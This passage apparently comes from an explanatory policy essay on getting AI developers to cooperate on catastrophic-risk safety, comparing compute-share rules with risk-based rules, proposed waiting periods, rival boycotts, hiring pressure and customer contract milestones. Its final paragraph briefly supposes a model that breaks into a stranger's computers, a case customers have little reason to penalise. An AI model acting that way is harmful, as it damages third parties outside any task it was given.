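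The group considers the fourth option best if the government implements it well, because it targets the danger itself and rewards safer methods. But the second option is plausibly stronger against a developer that is feigning cooperation. Auditors can measure a share of computing power, while estimates of catastrophic risk leave a lot of room for argument. A hostile government could also use such estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas the same compute shares would apply to everyone.

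Publication makes the second option harder to abuse, which matters because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. If a company has to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, it gains little by using that share for capabilities, since its competitors get the results too. However, researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work.

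The proposed nine-month wait is at least three times as long as Amodei's. The group admits that a 1 per cent monthly risk is "enormously high". It chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### What rivals and customers can do themselves

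A developer that suspects a rival of feigning cooperation can withhold its own next step and say publicly what would persuade it to resume. It should decide this alone, since a joint boycott could raise the antitrust problems described earlier. It should not retaliate by dropping its own safeguards, because that would endanger everyone and do little harm to the rival that stalled.

Competition for staff is another source of pressure. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is his own account, and Zvi worries that candidates may name the practice partly to show that they fit in. A developer that is feigning cooperation might also copy only the part of the practice that candidates can see.

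Customers can write conditions into their contracts. A bank that pays a developer $20 million a year could withhold a quarter of that, or $5 million, until an independent evaluator confirms that the developer met its latest milestone. In the earlier example, a breach worth $1 billion with a 25 per cent chance of detection required a penalty of more than $4 billion, so more than 800 such customers would have to do the same. A few very large buyers could have a similar effect if they could switch to another developer.

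Customers are most likely to insist on milestones that protect them, such as keeping their data secure. They have less reason to withhold payment over a model that breaks into a stranger's computers. Chemical companies similarly had less reason to cut emissions than to prevent explosions in their own plants.
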